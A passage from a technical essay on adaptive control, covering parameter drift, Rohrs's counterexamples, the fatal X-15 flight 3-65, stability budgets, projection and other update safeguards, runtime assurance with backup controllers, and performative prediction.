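| 0 | 4.0 | 0.250 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 0.140 | 0.22 |
| 30 | 9.9 | 0.101 | 0.16 |
| 60 | 12.3 | 0.081 | 0.13 |
| 127 | 15.7 | 0.064 | 0.10 |

For two minutes, anyone watching only the deviation would see steady improvement. Past the limit, x oscillates more and more widely. The larger deviations raise the gain faster, which makes the oscillation grow faster still.

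This is parameter drift, in which the disturbance alone moves the gain while the plant stays the same. The earlier proof fails because the disturbance d adds the term xd to the rate of change of V, making it −kx² + xd. When x = d/θ, this rate equals d²(θ − k)/θ², so V rises whenever the gain θ is above k.

Slower adaptation or a smaller disturbance only postpones the instability. The general formula is θ³ = 64 + 3gd²t. With g at 1 instead of 10, the gain takes 21 minutes to reach the limit. With g at 10 and a disturbance of 0.1, it takes three and a half hours, so the controller would pass a one-hour test.

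Controllers that estimate a model of the plant can also drift. Jacklin explains that once good control leaves little movement to learn from, the estimator ends up fitting sensor noise.

### Rohrs's counterexamples

Gains can drift even when the adaptation rule is able to lower them, which θ' = gx² cannot do. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) showed this for model reference control in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*.

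The designer of the simulated plant believes that its output x follows a simple equation, x' = −x + 2u. The real plant also has a short lag between the command u and its effect. The lag dies away about fifteen times as fast as the plant's main response, so a designer would naturally leave it out. Engineers call such omitted effects unmodelled dynamics, and every physical system has some.

The controller is u = −θ₁x + θ₂r, and both gains adapt to the mismatch e with the reference model: θ₁' = ex and θ₂' = −er. They start at 0.65 and 1.14. Without the lag, the loop would be stable for any positive θ₁. With the lag, the plant's equations imply that a loop with θ₁ held fixed is stable only below about 17, and at that limit it oscillates at 16.1 radians per second (2.6 cycles per second).

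| Command r | Disturbance added to the output | Time plotted (seconds) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | 20 | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | 20 | No instability |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | 72 | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | 560 | Output seems to settle, then becomes unstable |
| 0 | 3 | 1,120 | Output seems to settle, then becomes unstable |

In the last row, the command and the reference model both stay at zero, so e equals the measured output and the rule for θ₁ becomes the square of that output, as in the one-gain example. The same slow approximation predicts that θ₁ will reach 17 after about 800 seconds.

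A wave-shaped disturbance has a similar effect. It appears both in e and in the measured x, and the update rule multiplies the two. A wave multiplied by itself is never negative, so the running total of the product grows for as long as the wave lasts. Rohrs and colleagues found that with a constant command, θ₁ drifted at every disturbance frequency they tried. The time to instability was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remained in the output, just as gd² determines the speed in the formula above. Filtering the signals did not solve the problem.

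The instability in the first row of the table has a different cause. At 16.1 radians per second, the plant responds half a cycle late, so a correction that should reduce the error adds to it. The update rule keeps strengthening that correction until the error reinforces itself and grows. This happened while the gains were still well inside the range that is stable when they are held fixed.

Rohrs and colleagues concluded from these results that engineers could not use the published algorithms with confidence on plants with unmodelled dynamics. They had presented early versions of the work at conferences since 1980, and it was the subject of lively dispute. In a commentary printed after their article, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström accepted the simulations but blamed the choice of command. A constant command cannot determine both gains, so disturbances can push the gains along a curve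 of pairs that track the command equally well.

Åström's argument holds for the gain pairs (1, 1.5) and (17, 17.5). Both keep the output exactly at a constant command, but the first leaves a wide margin of stability and the second is on the edge of instability. A large, slow wave in the command would determine both gains and keep them steady. Åström suggested that without such a wave, the controller should add a test signal or stop adapting, following the rule "don't fit a model to bad data".

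Rohrs and colleagues agreed that such commands help but doubted they were enough. The waves that destabilized their system also met the usual definition of sufficient excitation, so the command has to be rich at low frequencies specifically, and strong enough to outweigh the disturbance. Even then, the system may tolerate only a very small disturbance or modelling error. Designers can also restrict the commands, but not the disturbances. The two sides disagree more about how far a designer can rely on good data than about the cause.

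Later work changed the algorithms. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, guarantees robustness to unmodelled dynamics by keeping the parameters within a boundary, though only for linear plants whose full state the controller can measure. Nguyen, at NASA, corrected the update rule so that the loop behaves like an ordinary linear system when adaptation is very fast, which lets standard methods apply. The counterexamples are therefore evidence against particular update rules, not against adaptation in general.

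### The X-15 accident

No one intended the gains in these simulations to reach the edge of instability, but the engineers who built the adaptive controller for the third X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, deliberately kept its gains there.

A B-52 bomber released the X-15 at about 45,000 feet. As the X-15 climbed towards space, the air became too thin for its control surfaces to have much effect. On the way down, they became effective again within minutes. A gain suited to one part of the flight was therefore badly wrong for another. The MH-96 controller, made by Minneapolis-Honeywell, first flew on the X-15 in December 1961.

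NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the aircraft's MH-96 control system worked. The system compared the aircraft's rate of rotation with that of a reference model and multiplied the difference by an adjustable gain. A higher gain made the aircraft follow the model more closely, so the system raised the gain until the control loop began to oscillate, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation below a preset strength.

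The method did not require designers to have precise aerodynamic data or a table of gains, and the aircraft responded in nearly the same way in almost all aerodynamic flight conditions. Pilots generally rated the adaptive system at least as highly as the fixed-gain systems on the other two X-15s, especially during re-entry. However, NASA also found that a pilot's own commands could cause the system to cut the gain at a bad moment. At other times the gain rose above its critical value, and the aircraft's motions grew because of play in the mechanical controls and limits in the electronics.

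On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the aircraft on its 65th flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give this sequence:

| Time after release | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 0 s | Electrical arcing from an experiment's motor in the right wingtip disturbs the aircraft's power supply |
| 1 min 21 s | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
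| 1 min 33 s | Adams begins a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre and exceeds the specified angles; the nose starts to drift to the right |
| 2 min 21 s | Adams reports that the pitch and roll dampers have disengaged |
| 2 min 58 s | Adams takes direct control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air |
| 3 min 46 s | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 3 min 54 s | Adams reports a spin |
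| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft leaves the spin and enters an upside-down dive |
| 4 min 30 s | The MH-96 enters a limit cycle |
| 4 min 47 s | The aircraft begins to break up |

The MH-96 entered a limit cycle, an oscillation that sustains itself at a steady size. It drove the control surfaces back and forth to the ends of their travel at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. According to Barshi and colleagues, the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft, and Adams died.

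The engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to enter limit cycles at or near maximum gain. In thin air, the gain rose to its maximum because the surfaces had little effect. The dive then took the aircraft into dense air, where the same gain was far too high. A surface moving at top speed also falls behind its commands, which has much the same effect as the delay in the one-gain example. This probably explains why the oscillation persisted.

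The adaptive gain was one of several causes. Nobody had required an environmental test of the experiment whose motor disturbed the power supply. Ground controllers had signs of trouble from the first minute, yet told Adams that the flight looked "real good". The main attitude display had two modes, and Adams seems to have mistaken one for the other. Adams also left the MH-96 on when taking direct control of the rockets. Barshi and colleagues judge that switching it off would probably have prevented the limit cycle, and that the aircraft would very likely have been recoverable if the controllers had ended the mission when they saw the malfunctions. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) similarly traces the pilot's decisions to combined failures of power, flight control and instruments.

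In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky asked whether a modern adaptive controller would have coped with the electrical fault. They simulated the aircraft and the MH-96 in detail, representing the fault as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb, and fell in a spin, with a limit cycle in the adaptive gain.

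They then replaced the MH-96 with a controller based on Lyapunov theory. It started from stored gains for ten points along the planned flight, added adaptive terms of limited size, and accounted for how far the control surfaces could move. The aircraft completed the flight almost as well with the same fault as without it.

Dydek and colleagues went further than their simulation supports when they concluded that every X-15 flight would have been safe with such a controller. They assumed the 80 per cent loss, and their simulated fault persisted, whereas the real electrical disturbance ended eight seconds before Adams reported the spin. They modelled the pilot as a simple feedback loop, which left out the misread display and the reassurance from the ground. The simulation also failed to reproduce the recovery from the spin, which came just before the fatal limit cycle.

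The new controller also measured more of the aircraft's motion and had a better non-adaptive part. Without a test of that part alone, the comparison can't show how much the new update rule contributed. The experiment does show that the choice of adaptive controller can determine whether a simulated aircraft survives a severe fault. A later version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), more cautiously describes how the controller and the aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

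*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one in aerospace to kill crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. This single case is hard to turn into a risk estimate because few crewed vehicles have flown with such systems. The third X-15 had completed 64 flights before the accident.

### Stable at every gain, unstable in motion

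Rohrs's first simulation became unstable at gains that would have been safe if they had stayed still. A simpler example shows how this is possible. A mass slides along a track with a little friction, and a controller pushes it back towards the middle with a force of θ times its distance x. With v for its speed, the equation is

v' = −θx − 0.1v

With any fixed positive gain, the mass swings back and forth and gradually comes to rest. Each half-swing is about 15 per cent smaller than the last at a gain of 1, and about 8 per cent smaller at a gain of 4.

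Now suppose the gain is 1 whenever the mass moves away from the middle and 4 whenever it moves back. The weak push lets the mass travel a long way, and the strong push then returns it at high speed. Each half-swing is 1.78 times as large as the last, so after ten of them the swing is more than 300 times its original size. An engineer who tested the system with the gain frozen at 1, at 4, and at every value between them would find it stable each time.

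This cannot happen in the simple plant x' = (a − θ)x without delay, because x shrinks whenever the gain θ is above a. The mass has both a position and a speed, and changing the gain at the wrong moments adds energy as the mass oscillates. A delay or a hidden lag can make a simple plant vulnerable in the same way.

Slow changes are safe, and a Lyapunov function gives a speed limit. For the mass, a suitable one is

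V = (v² + θx² + 0.1xv)/2

With the gain fixed, V' = −0.1V, so V shrinks by about 10 per cent a second. A moving gain adds θ'x²/2 to V', because V depends on θ. For gains of 1 or more, x²/2 is never more than about V. If the gain moves no faster than ρ (rho), the added term is therefore at most ρV, and V still shrinks if ρ is below 0.1 per second. Below that speed, the gain takes more than 30 seconds to go from 1 to 4.

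Eslami and Yu state the general condition:

Lρ < γ

Here γ (gamma) is the rate at which V shrinks when the parameters are frozen, ρ is the highest speed at which the parameters move, and L measures how sensitive V is to them. For the mass, γ is 0.1 and L is about 1. The condition applies only if the system is stable, with the same γ, when frozen at any parameter values it may reach.

That requirement explains why a limit on the adaptation rate would not have stopped the drift in the one-gain example. The gain was rising by only 0.04 per second when it crossed 15.7 and left the stable range. The gain on the mass stayed within its stable range but moved too fast. A controller may therefore need both a parameter envelope to address drift and a rate limit to address harmful movement.

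### A shared stability budget

Some systems switch between controllers while they adapt. Each switch can make V jump, because what counts as a small deviation for one controller may be a large one for another. If ν (nu) is the largest factor by which V can jump, Eslami and Yu require that

average time between switches > ln ν / (γ − Lρ)

This is called a dwell-time condition. If the gains of 1 and 4 belong to two separate controllers for the mass, ν is about 4. With no other adaptation, the switches must be at least 13.9 seconds apart on average. In the unstable pattern above, the switches come every 1.2 seconds. If adaptation inside the controllers uses up half of γ, the minimum time doubles to about 28 seconds. Faster adaptation inside the controllers therefore requires slower switching between them, even if the adaptation and the switching would each be safe alone.

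Eslami and Yu combine all such effects in one budget:

γ > Lρ + Dη + βτ + (ln ν₁)/T₁ + (ln ν₂)/T₂

The first term, Lρ, accounts for adaptation. Dη accounts for changes to the objective, where η (eta) is their speed and D is the sensitivity of V to them. βτ accounts for delay, where τ (tau) is the total time spent on sensing, reasoning, calling tools and making decisions. The last two terms account for switching between controllers and rearranging the workflow, where T₁ and T₂ are the average times between those events. In strict fixed-structure adaptation, only the adaptation and delay terms remain, so the condition becomes γ > Lρ + βτ.

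In one of their simulated cases, γ is 0.609. Adaptation costs 0.120, delay 0.075 and switching 0.197:

0.609 − 0.120 − 0.075 − 0.197 = 0.217

The result is positive, so by the theorem, the deviation will die out. Switching twice as often would raise the last deduction to 0.394 and reduce the result to only 0.020. In a system with several AI agents, different agents may control the adaptation, the delay and the switching, so no single agent can check the budget. Eslami and Yu suggest a supervisor or an agreed division of the budget.

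In another case the terms subtracted from γ add up to 5.271, more than eight times γ, which leaves −4.662. The theorem then does not guarantee stability, but this does not mean the system is unstable, because the conditions are sufficient for stability, not necessary. Eslami and Yu call them conservative. For example, raising the gain of the mass on the track once from 1 to 4 in one second exceeds the speed limit thirtyfold, yet the swings die out afterwards as they would at any fixed gain.

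The simulations are also weak evidence for the adaptation cost. As printed, the equation for the simulated plant is

x' = (matrix for the active controller) × x + (a second matrix) × (x a short time earlier)

The parameter θ has its own update rule, but it affects neither the simulated plant nor the choice of controller. Adaptation therefore cannot destabilize this plant, however fast it is, and the simulation cannot test whether 0.120 is the right amount to deduct for adaptation.

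The starting figure is also doubtful. For one of the two controllers, the printed numbers give a slowest decay rate of 0.609 without the delayed term, but only about 0.10 with that term included and the delay set to zero. The budget deducts only 0.075 for delay, so it overstates how fast the plant can recover while that controller is active.

The theorem behind the full budget has a further problem. It requires V to be at least some fixed multiple of θ², and also to shrink towards zero while θ is frozen, which is impossible unless θ is zero. The theorem on adaptation and switching alone avoids this contradiction because it ties V only to the plant's deviation. The same change would probably repair the full version without changing the arithmetic.

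These objections don't refute the general idea that adaptation, delay and switching all reduce the same margin. Finding the constants for a real system is harder. An engineer can measure delays and impose a value of ρ by limiting how far the parameters move at each update. But γ and L require a function V that works for every permitted parameter value, and finding one usually requires a good model of the plant. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that this may be difficult when a language model makes the decisions, and they leave out errors in how it interprets language.

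If a language model only tunes a motor's gains, engineers can still derive the Lyapunov function V from the motor's equations. When a company updates a coding assistant's weights based on users' reactions, no comparable equations describe the users, and there is no agreed quantity that should return to zero.

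## Bounds, rate limits and fallback controllers

The gain that drifted from 4 to 15.7 would have done no harm if the software had capped it at 10. A designer choosing such a limit has to know which gains are safe for every plant the controller may control. In the example, the plant's constant a lies between 0 and 3, and 0.1 seconds pass between measuring the deviation and acting on it.

### An envelope for one gain

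With the gain frozen, the lower limit is a itself. At the upper limit, where the deviation swings in a steady wave, the wave's angular frequency ω (omega) satisfies

ω / tan(0.1ω) = a

and the gain at the limit is √(a² + ω²). For a = 0 this gives 15.7, as before. For a = 3, ω is 13.5 and the limit is 13.9. Every frozen gain between 3 and 13.9 is therefore stable for the whole range of plants, and an envelope from 4 to 10 leaves a margin at both ends.

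The simplest way to enforce the envelope is to stop any update that would cross its edge, which engineers call projection:

θ' = 10x² while θ is below 10, and θ' = 0 once θ reaches 10

With a = 0 and a disturbance of 1, the gain θ follows θ³ = 64 + 30t and reaches 10 after 31 seconds. It then stays there, and the deviation stays at 0.1. This rule can only raise the gain, so the gain must settle inside the envelope, and testing frozen gains is enough. It would not be enough for a gain that can rise and fall, like the one on the sliding mass.

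The envelope also depends on the designer's figure for the delay.

| True delay (seconds) | Highest stable gain if a = 0 | Highest stable gain if a = 3 | Is every gain from 4 to 10 stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 31.4 | 29.5 | Yes |
| 0.10 | 15.7 | 13.9 | Yes |
| 0.13 | 12.1 | 10.2 | Yes, barely |
| 0.20 | 7.9 | 6.1 | No |

If the true delay is 0.2 seconds and a is 0, the gain passes the stable limit after 14 seconds, while still well inside the envelope. Projection later holds the gain at 10, where the oscillation more than doubles every second. Anyone who checked the parameter would find it within its approved range. A designer who allowed for a delay of 0.2 seconds would have to cap the gain at about 6. With that cap and a = 3, a disturbance of 1 would hold the plant 0.33 from its setpoint, compared with 0.14 at a gain of 10.

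With several parameters, the envelope is a region, and an update that would cross its edge may also contain useful movement along the edge. *Projection Operator in Adaptive Systems* (Lavretsky, Gibson and Annaswamy, 2011) analyses a method that removes only the outward part of the update. Suppose that the envelope is a circle around zero, two gains lie at its rightmost point, and the update rule gives a move of (2, 1). The first component points straight out of the circle, so the gains move by (0, 1) instead. In practice, the method reduces the outward part gradually as the parameters cross a strip at the edge.

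Lavretsky and colleagues prove that parameters that start inside the outer edge never cross it. They also show that projection never pushes the parameters away from the correct values, so the usual Lyapunov proof still works. This holds only if the correct values lie inside the envelope and the envelope is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

Bounds that are too tight can themselves cause oscillation. Xargay and colleagues tested an L1 adaptive controller on the autopilot of a small unmanned aircraft, with a simulated structural vibration added. After a disturbance, the controller's estimate hit its bounds and the output oscillated for about five seconds. They advise widening the bounds when this happens.

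### Dead zones, leakage, rate limits and resets

Other safeguards change the update rule. The table shows the effect of several of them on the drifting gain, with a = 0 and a delay of 0.1 seconds. The projection, dead zone and leakage settings all hold the gain at 10 when the disturbance is 1.

| Safeguard | Setting | Disturbance of 1 | Disturbance of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Unstable after 127 s | Unstable after 32 s |
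| Projection | Gain at most 10 | Stops at 10 | Stops at 10 |
| Dead zone | No update while the deviation is 0.1 or less | Stops at 10 | Unstable after 32 s |
| Leakage | σ = 0.01 | Settles at 10 | Unstable after 115 s |
| Rate limit | At most 0.1 per second | Unstable after 156 s | Unstable after 117 s |
| Timed reset | Back to 4 every 30 s | Peaks at 9.9 | Peaks at 15.4 |

A dead zone keeps the controller from learning from errors small enough to be noise:

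θ' = 10x² if x is larger than 0.1 in size, and 0 otherwise

The drawback is that the controller accepts a lasting deviation of up to 0.1. The designer also has to know how large the disturbance can be, because the gain keeps rising until it has pushed the deviation below 0.1. In *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Global Practical IOS and Zero Asymptotic Gain*, Karafyllis and Krstic (2023) combine a dead zone with an extra control term that grows faster than the deviation. For a certain class of plants, their controller prevents drift whatever the size of the disturbance. But a gain that stops rising can still be too high for a loop with a delay, so such a controller may also need a cap on the gain.

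Leakage, or σ-modification (sigma-modification), pulls the gain steadily back towards zero:

θ' = 10x² − σθ

Under a lasting disturbance d, with a = 0, the gain settles where θ³ = 10d²/σ. In *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control*, Karafyllis and Krstic (2024) study leakage on almost the same plant, with a = 3 and σ = 0.5. By their formula, leakage can make the plant settle 0.31 from its setpoint even with no disturbance. As the deviation shrinks, leakage lowers the gain until the controller can barely hold the plant, and only a remaining deviation keeps the gain from falling further. This remaining deviation depends on the unknown a, so the designer cannot calculate it in advance.

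Letting the gain leak towards a trusted value avoids much of this problem. With −σ(θ − 4) in place of −σθ, the gain returns to 4 in quiet periods. A gain of 4 stabilizes every plant in the expected range, so the offset disappears along with the disturbance.

A rate limit caps how fast the parameter may move:

θ' = the smaller of 10x² and 0.1

The rate limit guards against gains that move too fast. It only slows drift, mostly when the disturbance is large. It also slows adaptation when the plant really changes. If damage raised a to 5 while the gain was 4, the gain would need ten seconds to catch up. By then the deviation would have grown about 150-fold even without the delay, and more with it. Lowering the adaptation rate g also slows the gain, but only in proportion, so a large error can still move it fast.

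Freezing stops all updates, and resetting returns the gain to a stored value. Freezing keeps the current gain, so it has to happen before that gain is dangerous. In the drift example, the deviation doesn't show that the gain is becoming dangerous. *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024) shows the same pattern in a simulation with four adjustable parameters, where control stayed very good while the parameters grew without bound. A timed reset doesn't depend on detecting the danger, but in the drift example each reset makes the deviation jump from 0.1 to 0.25.

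### What the filter in L1 control does

L1 adaptive control limits the output rather than the parameters. Suppose that the plant is x' = ax + u and the designer wants the deviation to decay as x' = −mx. The ideal output is then −(a + m)x. The controller estimates this output and passes the estimate through a low-pass filter:

u' = k × (estimated ideal output − u)

With k = 10, the filter passes almost all of a wave at 1 radian per second but only a tenth of a wave at 100 radians per second. For NASA's model aircraft, Xargay and colleagues chose filters that let the loop tolerate at least 0.1 seconds of extra delay or a doubling of its gain.

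Every such filter also adds lag. Placing the same filter after the one-gain controller lowers the highest stable gain for a = 3 from 13.9 to 7.4, so the envelope from 4 to 10 would no longer be safe. A designer therefore has to choose the safeguards together.

Ortega and Panteley (2014), in *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control*, argue that the filter makes the adaptation pointless. If the estimate is exact, the term in brackets is −(a + m)x − u. By the plant's equation, u equals x' − ax, so the term becomes −(x' + mx) and a drops out. Adding up u' = −k(x' + mx) over time gives, apart from a constant set by the starting conditions,

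u = −k × (x + m × accumulated x)

This is the heating controller's proportional-integral formula, with fixed gain k and integral time 1/m. Ortega and Panteley prove that the L1 controller's output equals the output of this fixed controller plus a term caused by estimation errors. The extra term decays to zero if the system stays within bounds. If the fixed controller cannot stabilize the plant, the L1 controller cannot either. The proof covers linear plants whose full state the controller can measure.

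*Voltage Control of DC Islanded Microgrids* (2018) defends L1 control against a critique of its robustness, arguing that the critique wrongly places the filter at the input to the reference model. This reply does not affect the algebra above, in which the filter acts on the controller's output.

Xargay and colleagues flew a version of Rohrs's experiment on the small unmanned aircraft. The L1 system stayed stable, and its tracking worsened gradually as the command became too fast for the filter. Ortega and Panteley consider such successes unsurprising because a fixed proportional-integral controller is already robust. A flight with the equivalent fixed controller would help show how much the adaptation contributed. For plants that the proof covers, the result would also simplify approval, since a reviewer could start by testing the fixed controller.

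### A rocket with several safeguards

NASA's Space Launch System, the rocket that carried the uncrewed Artemis I mission on 16 November 2022, combines several of these methods. As VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023) describe in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, a conventional gain-scheduled controller steers the rocket, and the adaptive part only multiplies its output by a number k. In simplified form, the update rule is

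k' = c × (up − down − (k − 1))

The "up" term grows when the rocket responds too weakly compared with a reference model. The "down" term grows when fast oscillations appear in the steering commands, an idea the designers took from adaptive controllers of the X-15 era. The last term, leakage, pulls k back towards 1, where the conventional controller acts alone. The early design kept k between 0.5 and 2, and the version that flew also had limits and a filter on changes to k.

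NASA's engineers checked stability with the gain k frozen at its limits. They also used the circle criterion, which covers any variation in gain between two limits. They had a Lyapunov proof for a modified version of the "up" and leakage terms. They knew of no such method for the "down" term, so they analysed it by approximating its response to waves. In simulation, the adaptive part increased the gain error the rocket could tolerate by a factor of about 1.8 on average.

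During the launch, k stayed within 10 per cent of 1, except in one axis for about 20 seconds as the boosters burned out. It varied more in roll than the simulations had predicted, probably because of friction in the engine bearings. The flight is good evidence that the adaptive part did no harm in normal conditions, but much weaker evidence that it could rescue the rocket in abnormal ones, since the rocket hardly needed the adaptation.

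### Switching to a verified backup

All these methods require access to the parameters or to the controller's internal signals. A runtime monitor can instead observe the plant and replace the adaptive controller when necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the Simplex architecture, in which an unverified complex controller runs alongside a verified backup, and a verified switch selects which of them controls the plant. ASTM F3269, an industry standard, applies this approach to aircraft. One example is the system that keeps F-16 fighters from hitting the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up.

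*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) describes a switching rule in which a monitor predicts the plant's next state under the complex controller's command. If that state is safe, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise, a backup controller takes over.

A state should count as safe only if the backup can still recover from it. Suppose that a is 2, so an uncorrected deviation grows at a rate of twice its size. Suppose also that the actuator can counter a rate of at most 4, and that a deviation of 3 would damage the plant. At a deviation of 2.5, the plant is still undamaged, but the deviation is growing at a rate of 5 and the backup can counter only 4. Switching to the backup then only delays the damage. The limit for recovery is a deviation of 2, where the two rates are equal.

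With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the monitor has to act earlier still. In the worst case, the adaptive controller is pushing at full strength in the wrong direction, and its last commands keep taking effect until the backup's first command arrives. A deviation of 1.27 grows to 2 in that time, so the monitor must switch to the backup by 1.27. If a could be as high as 3, it must switch by 0.64, so greater uncertainty about the plant shrinks the region in which the adaptive controller can work.

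In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby proposes monitoring a Lyapunov function as a guardrail. The function in the earlier proof depends on the unknown *a*, but one for a fixed backup controller need not, so a monitor can compute it from the measured deviation. Rushby finds this arrangement attractive for replacing large tables of gains, because the backups must be safe but need not perform well, and they should cost less to certify.

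Rushby doubts that an adaptive controller with a certified backup could rescue a damaged aircraft. The certified controller assumes an intact aircraft, so after damage the pilot or an automatic switch would have to disable it to let the adaptive controller work freely. Rushby thinks the automatic switch would be impossible to certify and that pilots would never use a manual one. The backup is therefore least reliable after damage, which is designers' strongest reason for using adaptation.

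### Exploring without crossing a limit

An adaptive system may learn faster by trying unfamiliar settings, and safe exploration means doing so without crossing a safety limit. SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes parameters by experiment, assumes that safety cannot change too steeply from one setting to the next. Suppose a safety score must not fall below 0, a gain of 6 scores at least 3, and the score changes by no more than 2 per unit of gain. All gains from 4.5 to 7.5 are then safe to try. This guarantee depends on the assumed rate of change being high enough. If the score can actually change by 4 per unit, a gain of 7.5 might score −3.

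A control barrier function applies a similar idea to the plant's state. It is a number h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and the controller must prevent it from going below zero. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, compute h by simulating a backup manoeuvre from the present moment and finding how close it would come to any limit. They then blend two commands:

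output = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ = e^(−βh)

If β is 0.01 per foot, for example, the backup's share λ is under 1 per cent when the smallest margin is 500 feet, 37 per cent at 100 feet and 100 per cent at zero. The backup therefore takes control gradually, rather than all at once as with a Simplex switch.

The proof requires the plant's equations, the backup and the safety functions to be locally Lipschitz, meaning they have no jumps or infinitely steep slopes. The pilot's command must also be locally Lipschitz in the aircraft's state, although it may jump over time. The backup must bring the aircraft into a region and be able to keep it there. Most importantly, the model must be accurate. Singletary and colleagues modeled the aircraft as a single point, with simple delays in its response and no wind.

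The system was tested in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in 14 scenarios over five flights. In one, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then dive below 18,700, and the aircraft stayed between the two. It bobbed up and down slightly near the limits because the blend kept shifting between pilot and backup. The 4 g acceleration limit held less exactly. For that limit the software only capped the command, and the measured acceleration overshot by fractions of a g because the real actuators were more complicated than the model.

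In these flights, the filter supervised a human pilot rather than an adaptive controller. A pilot who deliberately tries to exceed the limits is still a demanding test, and the method does not rely on the pilot trying to stay within them. The flights did not test what happens when the aircraft changes and the model behind h becomes wrong.

### Why weights have no comparable envelope

For the one-gain plant, a formula converts each gain into a statement about stability. No such formula exists for the weights of a large network, and the convex envelope that projection needs can fail even with two weights. Take a tiny network whose output is

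max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x)

With weights of 1 and −1, the output is the absolute value of x, so an alarm connected to it would detect large deviations in either direction. Weights of −1 and 1 give the same output. Halfway between the two settings, both weights are 0 and the alarm never sounds. Any convex envelope that contains both settings also contains this midpoint.

A designer could instead keep the weights within a small envelope around one good setting, but small movements in many weights can add up. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 inputs, each 1 or −1, and each weight may move by 0.001. If the movements are random, the neuron's sum typically changes by about 0.1. If every movement has the same sign as its input, the sum changes by 10. Gradient descent produces such aligned movements because each input helps determine which way its weight moves. Limiting the worst case to 0.1 would leave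 each weight only 0.00001 to move, which could prevent useful learning.

For these reasons, some recent work puts the limit on behaviour. For example, Kaczér and colleagues tested a KL penalty on language models in 2025, which discourages change but doesn't strictly bound it. A barrier filter like the one on the F-16 sets a firmer limit, and it doesn't depend on how many weights produced the command. But it requires a model of the plant and a working backup controller, and neither is available for most of what a language model does.

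A filter that prevents every collision can still let a vehicle fail at its task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore describes a check on whether a high-level command would let the vehicle reach its remaining checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. The check covers the whole journey rather than the next few seconds, but someone still has to specify the mission's requirements.

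Image recognition has no equations of motion to support such a check. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) presents a framework designed for the US Navy, which wants to track aircraft on ships' decks with networks that keep learning. Each network has a reserved set of weights and an active set that learns. The active set replaces the reserved set only if it meets the performance standards and the reserved set either fails them or, in one mode, performs worse than the active set. The operator can also require human approval. A monitor can alert users, start retraining or shut the system down.

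Experiments tested parts of the framework on small images of handwritten digits that gradually rotated. A network trained on rotations of up to 10 degrees classified every digit correctly at 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22 per cent at 90 to 120. Retraining during operation extended the range considerably when the rotation changed slowly, but made no significant difference when it changed quickly. Since nobody labels the live images, the monitor cannot measure accuracy directly and relies on the network's confidence and the images' similarity to the training data. These signals correlated with accuracy, but they provide no guarantee like the one that holds the gain at 10.

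## How an approved objective can produce unapproved behaviour

Envelopes, rate limits and monitors keep a system within specified limits. Inside those limits, its behaviour depends on the objective and the data. If the system's decisions affect the data it learns from, its behaviour can change a great deal even though the approved objective stays the same.

A bank may predict that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charge a high interest rate. The larger repayments make default more likely. If the applicant does default, the system's next update uses this as evidence that the prediction was right. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative because they influence the outcomes they predict. This bank sees the outcome but has helped to cause it, whereas a lender with censored feedback never sees what rejected applicants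 would have done. The EU's AI Act has a rule about such feedback loops.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the data that arise when a system operates with parameters θ. Repeated updating then follows the rule

next θ = the value with the smallest average error on data from D(present θ)

Suppose that a health insurer forecasts the average cost of claims per customer and charges that amount as the premium. Each time the premium rises, some healthy customers leave, so the average cost of the remaining customers goes up by ε (epsilon) dollars for every extra dollar of premium:

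average cost = 400 + ε × premium

The forecast with the smallest squared error is the average cost itself, so every new premium is 400 plus ε times the old one.

| ε | First premium | After 1 update | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $400 | $600 | $700 | $788 | $800 | $800 |
| 0.9 | $400 | $760 | $1,084 | $1,874 | $2,745 | $4,000 |
| 1.2 | $400 | $880 | $1,456 | $3,972 | $12,860 | Never |

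The objective and the update rule are the same in every row, and only the customers' response differs. In practice, the process in the last row would end when the insurer had no customers left.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated updating settles at a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most the data can shift per unit change in θ, γ is the minimum curvature of the error measure, and β is the maximum rate at which the measure's slope can change. Neither γ nor β is related to the stability budget for switching controllers. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the limit on ε is 1, as in the table.

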